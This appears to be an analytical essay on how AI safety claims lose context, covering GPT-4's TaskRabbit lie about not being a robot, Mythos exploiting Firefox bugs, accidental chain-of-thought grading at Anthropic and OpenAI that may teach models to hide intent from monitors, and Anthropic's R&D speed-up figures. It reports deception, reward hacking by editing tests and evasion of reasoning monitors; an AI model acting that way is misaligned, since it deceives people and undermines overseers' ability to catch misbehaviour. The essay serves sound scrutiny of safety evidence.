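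The worker set up the account without asking any awkward questions. Logging in required another CAPTCHA, and GPT-4 planned to give that job to a copy of itself, which would not have helped. The researcher replaced this step with one pointing out that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 went back to the worker, who solved one puzzle. When the site then showed a second, the worker asked about robots and GPT-4 gave its false answer. The worker solved the second puzzle too, but it had timed out by the time GPT-4 submitted the solution. The researcher ended the run there, and GPT-4 never got into the account.

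Nobody told GPT-4 to deny being a robot, and the researcher did not write that line, although the fake name in the prompt may have nudged it towards concealment. ARC Evals also had a sensible reason for helping GPT-4, because it wanted to explore abilities "just beyond the reach of current models". The log is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could invent a plausible lie to complete a task, but poor evidence that it could plan and carry out such a scheme by itself.

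Most retellings merged the two claims:

- Vice covered the story early, when the system card was the main source. It quoted the first bullet, in which the model is already messaging the worker, so the instruction to hire someone had dropped out before the press got involved.
- Futurism made the opposite mistake. According to its article, the model "was prompted that it 'should not reveal that I am a robot'". In the system card, that line is the model's own reasoning. The prompt to reason out loud had become a prompt to deceive.
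- Gary Rivlin's book *AI Valley*, as quoted in the blog post *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, describes GPT-4 as "able to hire a human through TaskRabbit" and adds that it "then lied about it". The passage leaves out the instruction, the researcher at the browser and the hint.
- Harari (2024), in *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?*, wrote that GPT-4 "went on the online hiring site TaskRabbit and contacted a human worker". This also leaves out all three kinds of help. The human, in this version, "was duped and helped GPT-4 solve the CAPTCHA puzzle", with no mention of the failed login.

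Harari, a historian, then wrote in the *New York Times* that the incident "demonstrated" that GPT-4 had the equivalent of a theory of mind, meaning that it could work out how things look to another person and manipulate them. He used this as part of an argument for banning AI that pretends to be human. Such a ban may be a good idea anyway, but a single lie in a heavily assisted run cannot demonstrate such a general ability. Readers of the essay also had no way to know how much help GPT-4 had received.

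Some writers did get the fuller account. *Modern-day Ghost Stories* also quotes *TIME*, which reported that "researchers had to nudge GPT-4 with a hint". The same post points out that the main text of ARC's own web report describes the model navigating to the TaskRabbit website, while a note that appears only when readers hover over it says that a researcher simulated the browser. Given where this detail appeared, it's not surprising that journalists missed it.

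### 72% of the time

With Claude Mythos and the Firefox browser, the conditions disappeared at a different point. Anthropic tested whether Mythos could turn bugs in Firefox into working attacks. The podcaster Rob Wiblin summarised the result in a 2026 write-up, saying that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had managed it 1% of the time and that "Mythos could do it 72% of the time".

A critic on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, called this selective and misleading, and listed what the summary had left out:

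- The test environment imitated one version of Firefox, but without some critical defences.
- When Mythos fully succeeded, it nearly always used the same two bugs, which developers had since fixed.
- When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos fully succeeded only 4.4% of the time.

The 72% is a share of attempts, but a reader could easily mistake it for a share of bugs. A model that repeatedly finds the same two weaknesses can score very highly without being able to exploit much else.

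The 4.4% figure doesn't make the 72% figure wrong. If both models took the same test, the jump from 1% to 72% is evidence that Mythos was much better than Opus 4.6 at this kind of work. But neither 72% nor 4.4% measures how often Mythos would succeed against an up-to-date Firefox with all its defences. And a 4.4% success rate is not very comforting if an attacker can easily try again. One forum commenter objected that the critic was applying more rigour to the optimistic case for AI progress than to the sceptical one. The objection is fair, because people could also repeat "4.4%" without mentioning that Anthropic had first removed the two most useful bugs.

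Wiblin then concluded from Anthropic's reports that a model like this, given useful tools, could probably break out of "whatever software box we try to put it in", while acknowledging that Anthropic did not state this directly. The missing conditions matter a lot here, because a test without normal defences provides little evidence of how well those defences would hold. The critic also argued that better tools for finding bugs should help people build stronger boxes.

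In the TaskRabbit case, OpenAI's summary had already left out most of the conditions. In the Firefox case, the critic seems to have found the conditions in Anthropic's own reporting, so any reader who looked up the source could have found them too. Readers can't check an unpublished claim this way, because there is no fuller version to look up.

### What is different about AI safety writing

Much of the discussion of AI safety takes place in blog posts, on forums and on social media, with little peer review. Peer review would help, but probably less than one might hope. The 242 papers Greenberg studied came from the medical literature, where peer review is normal, and the contrary data was still overlooked.

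Informal writing has some advantages. A link takes the reader straight to the source, and a critic can reply within days. ARC Evals published its log within months of the system card, while 37 years passed between the opioid letter and the study of its citations. But a claim can be repeated without its correction. Harari's essay came out more than a year after the system card, when the log was already available. Social media makes this worse, because a short post has room for "72%" but not for a description of the test.

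People also move between developers and the organisations that evaluate them. Paul Christiano, for instance, worked on alignment at OpenAI before founding ARC, which then tested OpenAI's model. Former staff are useful evaluators because they know how training works and which questions to ask. But as a result of these moves, many of the experts whom outsiders treat as independent have the same friends and former colleagues. If three of them are confident that a company handles its training data carefully, they may all have heard it from the same person. A former employee may have seen the evidence, heard about it over lunch or assumed it, and a casual remark rarely makes clear which.

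Developers release new models every few months, and most people write about a model in its first few days, when they have little except the developer's own documents. They could not even run Mythos, because Anthropic had not released it to the public. By the time somebody has examined a claim properly, attention has moved to the next model.

People can also apply old claims to new models. Chan points out that a name like GPT-4 covers a family of models, which companies keep updating. ARC tested early versions, and OpenAI warned that the final one had improved in relevant ways. Most retellings call the tested model simply GPT-4. In this case, omitting the version could make the final model look less capable than it was.

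### What a citation study would measure

Researchers could map an AI safety claim in much the same way as Greenberg mapped the claim about β amyloid. They would pick one claim and collect every paper, post, news article, interview and policy document that repeats it. For each one, they would record:

- what the author cites, and whether that source contains evidence or merely repeats the claim;
- how many separate first-hand sources remain once they follow every chain to its end;
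- which conditions survive, such as the researcher at the browser or the two Firefox bugs;
- whether the author presents the claim as a possibility, as likely or as a fact;
- whether the author wrote after a correction came out, and mentions it.

Leung and colleagues found that 81% of articles citing a 1980 letter on opioid addiction did not mention that the patients it described were in hospital. A similar study could report what share of TaskRabbit retellings leave out the instruction to hire a human, and the two figures would be easy to compare.

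The work would be harder than in medicine because authors delete posts, podcasts have no reference lists, and private conversations leave no record to collect. Researchers would also have to judge what each author meant, which is why Leung and colleagues had two people read every article. *Micropublications* proposes a format that would make some of this easier by having authors cite a specific claim, not just a whole document, so that software could follow the chain of citations back to the original data and methods. AI developers could start more simply by giving each important claim in a system card its own link and stating the conditions next to it.

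## Case: whether developers train on their models' reasoning

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's chain of thought for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers. But this works only if training has not rewarded the model for making its reasoning look good, and outsiders have mostly had to take the developers' word that it has not.

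### Direct and indirect pressure

Suppose a model must fix a program so that it passes a set of tests. The model writes in its reasoning that it cannot find the bug and will change the tests, then does so. A grader that sees only the result may give this a high score. The model learns to cheat, but nothing discourages it from writing about the cheating, so an overseer who reads the reasoning can still catch it.

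A grader that also reads the chain of thought would give the same attempt a low score. The model can then score higher either by repairing the program or by changing the tests and leaving that out of its chain of thought. Training reinforces whichever earns more reward.

When the grader sees a model's reasoning, training puts direct pressure on that reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" did not stop most of its misbehaviour and made it hide its intent, which leaves an overseer less able to detect the misbehaviour by reading the reasoning.

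Indirect pressure can change the reasoning even if no grader sees it. The same network writes the chain of thought and the answer, so habits that training rewards in answers can also appear in the reasoning. Redwood Research says researchers have observed this. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher there, suspects that it affects Claude models in particular, because they don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and answers and sometimes do their thinking in the answer.

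A model can also inherit habits from an earlier model through supervised learning, in which it learns to imitate example texts that may include the earlier model's reasoning. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos Preview learned early in training from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had "some incentives to minimize harmful content" in their reasoning.

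So a developer could truthfully say that its graders never see the chain of thought, even though other parts of its training shaped how the model reasons.

### What the companies said in 2025

In 2025 Greenblatt compared what AI companies had said about training on their models' reasoning. OpenAI had told METR, which was evaluating GPT-5, that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had said nothing. Greenblatt found Anthropic's silence the most striking, because the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was otherwise very thorough. Greenblatt took the silence as some evidence that Anthropic did train on the chain of thought, but said it could easily be an oversight or a habit of secrecy.

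The Sonnet 4.5 card has a section on whether the model's reasoning is faithful, meaning whether it reflects what the model is actually doing. Anthropic wrote that it had no viable dedicated test of this, but expected the reasoning to be faithful enough to be useful for safety. It had reviewed a significant subset of data from late in training and found no case where the reasoning was clearly misleading about what the model did next. But the section does not mention whether any grader had seen the reasoning. The review is hard to interpret without that fact, because we would expect clean reasoning both from an honest model and from one that had learned to keep its reasoning clean.

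Anthropic addressed training in its next card, the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*. In the summary of the alignment assessment, the company wrote that it had no trusted measure of faithfulness, that it did not think safety currently depended on one, and that nothing about the training process "should actively compromise faithfulness".

The first version of Claude Opus 4.5's card also left the subject out. A reader pointed this out in Greenblatt's discussion thread and hoped it was a mistake. It probably was, because on 5 December 2025 Anthropic added the sentence ruling out rewards and penalties based on reasoning text. Anthropic wrote that the same was true of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. If so, Anthropic had not been hiding bad news when it said nothing on the subject for Sonnet 4.5.

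### Broad readings of narrow sentences

Someone else in the thread worried that companies would choose their words very carefully. A company might deny putting direct pressure on the chain of thought, and outside researchers would conclude that it had not trained on the reasoning at all. The company might only have meant that it had not deliberately penalised bad thoughts, as OpenAI did in its March 2025 experiment.

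The actual statements leave a lot of room for this:

| Statement | What a reader might conclude | What could still have happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to METR, on GPT-5: no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning | OpenAI did not train on the chain of thought | OpenAI trained on it for some other purpose |
| Anthropic's summary for Haiku 4.5: nothing about training should actively compromise faithfulness | Anthropic did not train on the chain of thought | Anthropic trained on it in a way it considered harmless |
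| Anthropic on Opus 4.5: no rewards or penalties in reinforcement learning based on the reasoning text | Training left the reasoning alone | The model imitated earlier models' reasoning, or pressure on its answers spilled over |

OpenAI's statement is the weakest of the three. Developers have little reason to train a model to hide its reasoning, but the worry is that it learns to do so as a side effect of other training. For example, OpenAI's safety training for o3 had the model imitate chains of thought, which may have contributed to the strange wording that researchers still argue about. A company could do this and still truthfully say that it hadn't pressured the model to hide anything. Greenblatt thought OpenAI's assurances were too general for outsiders to reach their own conclusions, though they were more than other companies had offered.

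Anthropic's sentence about Opus 4.5 is much more precise, and the qualification about prior models' reasoning text follows immediately. But in the changelog for the same update, Anthropic made a broader claim, describing the addition as clarifying that it had continued its practice of "refraining from training on the model's chain of thought". Teaching a model to imitate reasoning text is a form of training on a chain of thought, even if another model wrote the text. Someone who read only the changelog would have believed more than Anthropic had claimed in the card.

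So the worry about wording was justified, but these sentences are not evidence of bad faith, because a company that wanted to mislead people would be unlikely to put the qualification right after the claim.

### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic has disclosed three separate cases in which its training process exposed chains of thought to graders or other oversight.

- *Claude Opus 4.* Redwood Research attributes this case to unclear priorities, since Anthropic had apparently not settled whether it wanted to avoid training on the chain of thought. The company and METR cleared the matter up in 2025, in the pilot risk report on that model.
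- *Claude Opus 4.6.* A technical error exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Anthropic disclosed it in that model's system card.
- *Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.* A different technical error let reward code see the chain of thought. Anthropic disclosed it on 7 April 2026, in the risk update for Mythos Preview.

The third case was by far the larger of the two technical errors. Anthropic said it affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes, all in three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The company did not give a separate figure for the other two models, but Redwood's later review of OpenAI's post applied the 8% to all three models.

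Anthropic did not explain in this passage how it found the error. To protect intellectual property, it redacted the text directly after the sentence about Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in the public version. Technical staff can read the redacted text and some external reviewers will be able to, but the public cannot tell whether it is relevant to the question.

Reward code that has access to a model's reasoning does not necessarily put pressure on that reasoning. If the code only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total, the chain of thought cannot change the score. But Anthropic wrote that some of the reward code included preference models, which are trained to score responses the way people would. A preference model may well give an attempt a lower score if the reasoning includes a plan to cut corners, even if nobody instructed it to evaluate the reasoning. Anthropic accepted that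 the error would have applied some supervision to the chain of thought.

Anthropic does not know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that it affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. There is some suggestive evidence from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete a secret side task without giving itself away. In runs with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic called this a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. The error may have contributed, but Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, so it is unclear from this result how much of the change, if any, was due to the error.

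The disclosure did not overturn Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk from Mythos Preview was very low. The company had written that monitoring a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect attempts at harm. It relied on the weaker claim that if a topic does not appear legibly in the reasoning text, the model probably isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step thinking about it. A model that had learned to leave things out of its reasoning would also lose most of the benefit of thinking them through in writing.

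The disclosure affected some outside arguments more. Researchers had been debating whether large amounts of reinforcement learning make chains of thought drift from ordinary English. One participant complained that others had treated Claude's readable reasoning as evidence that such drift is avoidable, and argued that the disclosure undercut that evidence. The reply was that accidental exposure of the reasoning in a small share of episodes, with no instruction to grade it, might not explain its readability. Neither side could settle this without the training records.

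### Redwood Research's criticism

In a post about the three cases, Redwood Research argued that Anthropic's processes were inadequate. It said that after the smaller error in Opus 4.6, Anthropic should have changed its development process to prevent a repeat. But the larger error, which affected the same model, went unnoticed and carried over into Mythos Preview.

Redwood also argued that the larger error should have been cheap to find. Someone could have looked at 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. If 8% of episodes contain the error, the chance that none of the 100 does is:

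0.92^100 ≈ 0.0002

So a check like this would miss the error about once in 4,000 tries. If the smaller error affected one sample in 10,000, a check of 100 examples would miss it 99% of the time, and even a check of 10,000 would miss it 37% of the time. For problems this rare, Redwood suggested an automatic test that changes the chain of thought, leaves the rest of the transcript alone, and checks whether the score changes.

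Redwood estimated that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours of work, and that one person could have built a fairly reliable process to prevent it in a couple of weeks. Redwood made these guesses without having seen Anthropic's systems, and it called its account of what went wrong inside the company wild speculation. The spot check would also have worked only if the inspector knew that graders should not see the reasoning, which was not guaranteed after the confusion over Opus 4.

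Anthropic had already conceded part of this in the risk update, where it reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think the errors posed significant risks for a model as capable as Mythos Preview, but said they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". Redwood was also worried mostly about the future. As AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, people will have less time to check it, and the systems may miss mistakes like these or introduce them on purpose.

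Redwood qualified its criticism. It did not consider the errors representative of Anthropic's safety work, because the company did not rely much on readable reasoning and so had not made protecting it a priority. Greenblatt also guessed that spillover from training on answers, more than the accidents, explains why Claude models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. If that is right, a developer could keep every chain of thought away from its graders and still produce a model whose reasoning omits what an overseer most needs to see.

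### OpenAI's disclosure

In the same post, Redwood applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" where Anthropic had failed, and noted that OpenAI's models, such as o3, seemed quite willing to write about their intent to misbehave. The accidental grading that OpenAI disclosed later in 2026 affected several newer models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. Redwood's observations of o3 may have been correct, but they could not show how OpenAI had trained its later models.

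OpenAI found the problem by building software that automatically detects this kind of training and running it on past training runs. It then investigated whether the exposure had done any damage. Redwood Research reviewed the evidence, which was of three kinds:

- Graders that could see the chain of thought gave much the same scores as graders that could not.
- OpenAI's score for how well a monitor can catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. The company also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on this score, but did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.
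- In separate experiments, OpenAI applied various amounts of reinforcement learning to chains of thought and looked for changes in several of their properties. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and none produced the changes OpenAI was looking for.

The reviewer thought this removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern was about effects too small or too rare for these tests to catch. OpenAI's graders agreed with each other about as often when they could see the reasoning as when OpenAI only reworded their instructions. But rewording alone might change 3% of scores, so this comparison could miss a 1% change caused by seeing the reasoning.

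A 1% effect could still add up. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes. OpenAI did not publish the size of the training run, so the reviewer guessed that it might have involved ten trillion tokens, the short chunks of text that models process. The amount of text for which the reasoning changed the score could then be as high as:

10 trillion × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion tokens

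The reviewer thought this was plausibly more training than in almost any published study of how quickly reasoning becomes less candid.

The reviewer also described how serious damage could go undetected by all three kinds of evidence. Suppose the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered its score only in those episodes. That would be 15 in every million episodes (the review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake). During training, the model might keep the goal but stop mentioning it, with its reasoning otherwise unchanged. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this was unlikely but could not share their reasons, so the reassurance also depended on an unpublished claim.

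The reviewer estimated a chance of around 3% that the training had suppressed statements of this kind. Even if it had, any harmful plan would probably be visible in the model's reasoning. The main loss would be evidence about the model's goals that researchers would have wanted to see before training removed it. The problem could also spread if later models learned from this one's outputs.

### What only the developer can check

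Outsiders could not have found these errors by testing the models, since even the developers saw no clear effect. OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no difference in its monitoring score. Anthropic does not know whether the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, even though it has the model, its training records and the faulty code.

The developers did not know either until they found the errors in their own systems. Nothing in the disclosures suggests that staff at either company had been lying. It seems much more likely that they knew the company intended to keep the reasoning away from graders and assumed that the training runs had done so. One team's code can break such a policy without anyone noticing.

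Readers should therefore ask how a developer knows that its claim is true. "We do not train on the chain of thought" may only describe a policy. A company would provide much stronger evidence if it stated that it had searched the grader inputs for every episode of a particular model's training, explained how, and reported what it found. Outsiders would still have to trust the company about the result, but they would know that somebody had looked. OpenAI's detection software suggests that such searches are feasible.

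Anthropic's statement about Opus 4.5 may still be true. When the company disclosed the large error, it named Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but none of the three models that the statement covers. However, it did not say then how far back it had searched, and if it had assumed that it was still following its practice, it was wrong about the next generation of models.

Much less is known about Google DeepMind and xAI. Greenblatt found no statement from either in 2025, and Redwood's two 2026 posts discuss errors only at Anthropic and OpenAI. The lack of reported errors at Google DeepMind and xAI is no reason to think they train more carefully. Anthropic and OpenAI found and published their own errors, and a company that never checked would have none to report.

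## Case: how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

Throughout 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much its models speed up its own research. If AI helps a company build better models, and those models help even more with the next ones, progress could become very fast. Forecasters therefore want to know how large the effect is, but they can't measure it from outside. Unusually, Anthropic let METR study internal evidence for eleven weeks and publish a verdict. But Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and within days other people were basing forecasts on the verdict.

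### Staff surveys and the February report

The first figures came from asking employees. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the median answer in February 2026 was that AI doubled people's productivity (2x), and that the later figure for Claude Mythos Preview was 4x. An earlier survey of heavy users also had a median of 2x, but its mean was above 3x, so some people must have reported very large gains.

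It's hard to say what "4x" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one straightforward reading, which is that Anthropic would be just as well off without any of its AI tools if its technical staff worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood's author considered a gain of that size very unlikely. Anthropic had written that it took the survey result "seriously" and that the result matched its own experience of the model, which leaves unclear whether 4x was the company's view or only its employees' answer.

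Anthropic used a survey of this kind in its February risk report, where it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). In a review published in May, METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small sample. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

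METR also had a more basic objection. Anthropic had argued mainly that its models could not fully automate research, but a model that greatly speeds up human researchers could contribute to a catastrophe long before it replaces them.

METR also doubted that people can estimate their own gains. Its own survey, which asked about speed and value separately, shows why (METR, 2026). The median participant reported working 3x as fast with AI, but the median gain in the value of the work was only 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question. People can use AI to quickly do many things that weren't worth much. METR thought even the value figures might be too high.

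Experiments can instead underestimate how much AI speeds up work. METR also timed developers on tasks with and without AI, but 30% to 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR (2026) pointed out in February that the experiment therefore missed tasks on which AI helps most, and that its result was probably too low.

If METR had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. So the conclusion was probably right, but readers of the original report had no good reason to believe it. Anthropic gave METR more evidence than it gave the public, including an internal review and, according to METR's *Updated Review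 of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, some results from Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

### Eight times as much code

The next figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reported that the company's engineers produced 8x as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic warned that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that 8x was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Tom's Hardware noted that the post's figures were self-reported and unaudited, and that they came out days after the company filed to go public.

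Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that the figure still implied a large gain. Suppose a researcher spends half the time writing code and half on everything else, and every result needs a fixed amount of each. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the researcher could produce at most twice as many results, using twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code is too large for this, so researchers must be using extra code in place of other work, for instance by running many quick experiments when they would once have thought harder about a single one.

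Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to this and got a gain in research output of more than 2x from all of them. In one common formula, for example, output is the square root of code times other work. If code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by:

√8 ≈ 2.8

Kwa assumed that a line of code in 2026 was worth as much as one written before 2025. If models write twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and the same formula gives exactly 2. Kwa put the main caveats at the top of the post: colleagues at METR disagreed, and Claude had checked the maths but no other person had.

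Forecasters also used the staff surveys. The AI Futures Project, known for its *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when AI will automate AI research. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) required an estimate of how much AI sped up coding at the leading companies. Anthropic's April survey gave 4x. Daniel Kokotajlo settled on 2x after weighing that figure against METR's experiment, which had found 1.04x to 1.2x, and a private estimate of 1.7x from Ryan Greenblatt.

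The model extrapolates the gain over 1x. According to the surveys, that gain rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months and started from 2x, a gain of 1. The simple model assumes that AI can fully take over coding at 20x, a gain of 19. Reaching that takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. If Kokotajlo had taken the surveys at face value, starting from 4x with the gain doubling every two months, the answer would have been around January 2027.

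The paper assumed that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their gains, but pointed out that a constant bias would not hide the trend, because the reported gain would still have doubled more than three times in seven months. That is a fair point, but METR criticized the February survey's framing and sample as well as its bias, and the framing or sample could change from one survey to the next.

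### Two versions of the August report

On 14 August, Anthropic published its second risk report, which ran to 186 pages and covered events up to 15 July. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but less confidently, because its models were nearing the maximum score on its best tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) highlighted the claim that AI made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

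Anthropic also wrote a private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic wrote publicly that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

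The two versions don't contradict each other, because someone whose best guess is 1.9 can honestly say "not yet 2". But a reader of the public version would wrongly think Anthropic was confident that the true figure was below 2.

This omission matters because Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets a threshold at a factor of 2. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. The public wording left out the company's doubt about whether it had reached its own threshold. It's difficult to see how a rival developer could have exploited that doubt.

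According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) confirms that Anthropic shared a private version. Brinsa is the only source here for the private wording and the 1.97, but METR's own conclusion is consistent with Brinsa's account. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

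METR reviewed this section as part of a larger study. It published the review on 5 November, twelve weeks after the report came out and almost four months after the date the report covered. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to request an external review of the report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### What METR found in eleven weeks

METR published the larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried it out. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment,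 but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but, according to Brinsa, neither asked for nor received access to the models. Anthropic could also decline individual requests. METR could therefore examine how Anthropic interpreted its records much more thoroughly than it could check the records themselves.

The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into a single score. A statistical model estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is from whatever results exist, so not every model has to be tested on every benchmark. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are internal, so outsiders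 can't compare its scores directly with Epoch AI's.

METR looked for acceleration by comparing the slope of the scores before and after October 2025, and found that the later slope was 1.9 times as steep. One commenter puts the new trend at about 29 points a year. If that is right, the old trend was about 15 points a year, and Anthropic would have made almost two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

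METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. When METR varied the difficulty assumptions, the result ranged from 1.1, which would leave almost no acceleration to explain, to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

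METR based its overall verdict on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. Well-specified tasks are those that someone can state precisely and grade. Much of research consists of deciding what to try next, and the evidence covers that much less well.

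METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It also thought that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the pace first picked up.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff voted with emoji reactions, and on average they said the best internal model made them about 12x as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, research as a whole might speed up by less, because a researcher who sets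 up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for the result.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's text, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material. At the top of its assessment, METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR also included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

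The redactions covered the parts of the argument that readers would most want to check. Cotra reports that they included METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. They also included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI improving its own successors). METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but the public cannot see which possible bottlenecks it considered.

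According to METR, Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check. Avoiding speeding up competitors is one of the better reasons for secrecy. If Anthropic really has found ways to do research twice as fast, a detailed explanation could help competitors do the same, which people who worry about the speed of AI progress should not want. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

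Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the question. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. The redacted pages seem to contain no decisive proof, and experts who saw all of the evidence still disagreed about it.

### The forecasts built on the verdict

AP (2026) summarized the verdict for general readers the same day, writing that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This summary omits the verdict's reference to well-specified tasks.

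Cotra published a longer argument the next day, working out how much AI must be speeding up individual researchers if it has doubled Anthropic's overall progress. Better models come from more training compute and from better algorithms. If each used to contribute 5 points of progress a year, doubling the total from 10 to 20 with no change in compute growth would require 15 points from algorithms, three times as much as before. If algorithms had instead contributed two thirds of the old progress, they would need to contribute 2.5 times as much. Cotra used a range of 2x to 3x to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

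Better algorithms in turn require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, tripling the output takes nine times the labour. This gives a range of 4x to 9x. Cotra then raised the estimate to about 10x, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Cotra called the result very uncertain, and the arithmetic shows how uncertain it is. With compute and algorithms contributing equally, and before any adjustment for AI's share or for easy ideas running out, METR's low figure of 1.3x would imply a labour gain of only about 2.6x:

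(13 − 5) / 5 = 1.6, and 1.6² ≈ 2.6

METR's high figure of 3x would imply 25x. Cotra found it striking that 10x was so close to the 12x from the Slack polls. But the calculation can produce anything from 2.6x to 25x, so it would have been compatible with almost any number the staff gave.

Cotra also judged that Anthropic had already crossed its policy threshold. Anthropic had just told investors, in the filing for its stock-market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. But the threshold compares current progress with the *fastest* sustained rate before AI helped much. METR compared current progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which Brinsa notes was relatively slow for Anthropic. A 2x acceleration over a slow period could be less than 2x over the fastest one.

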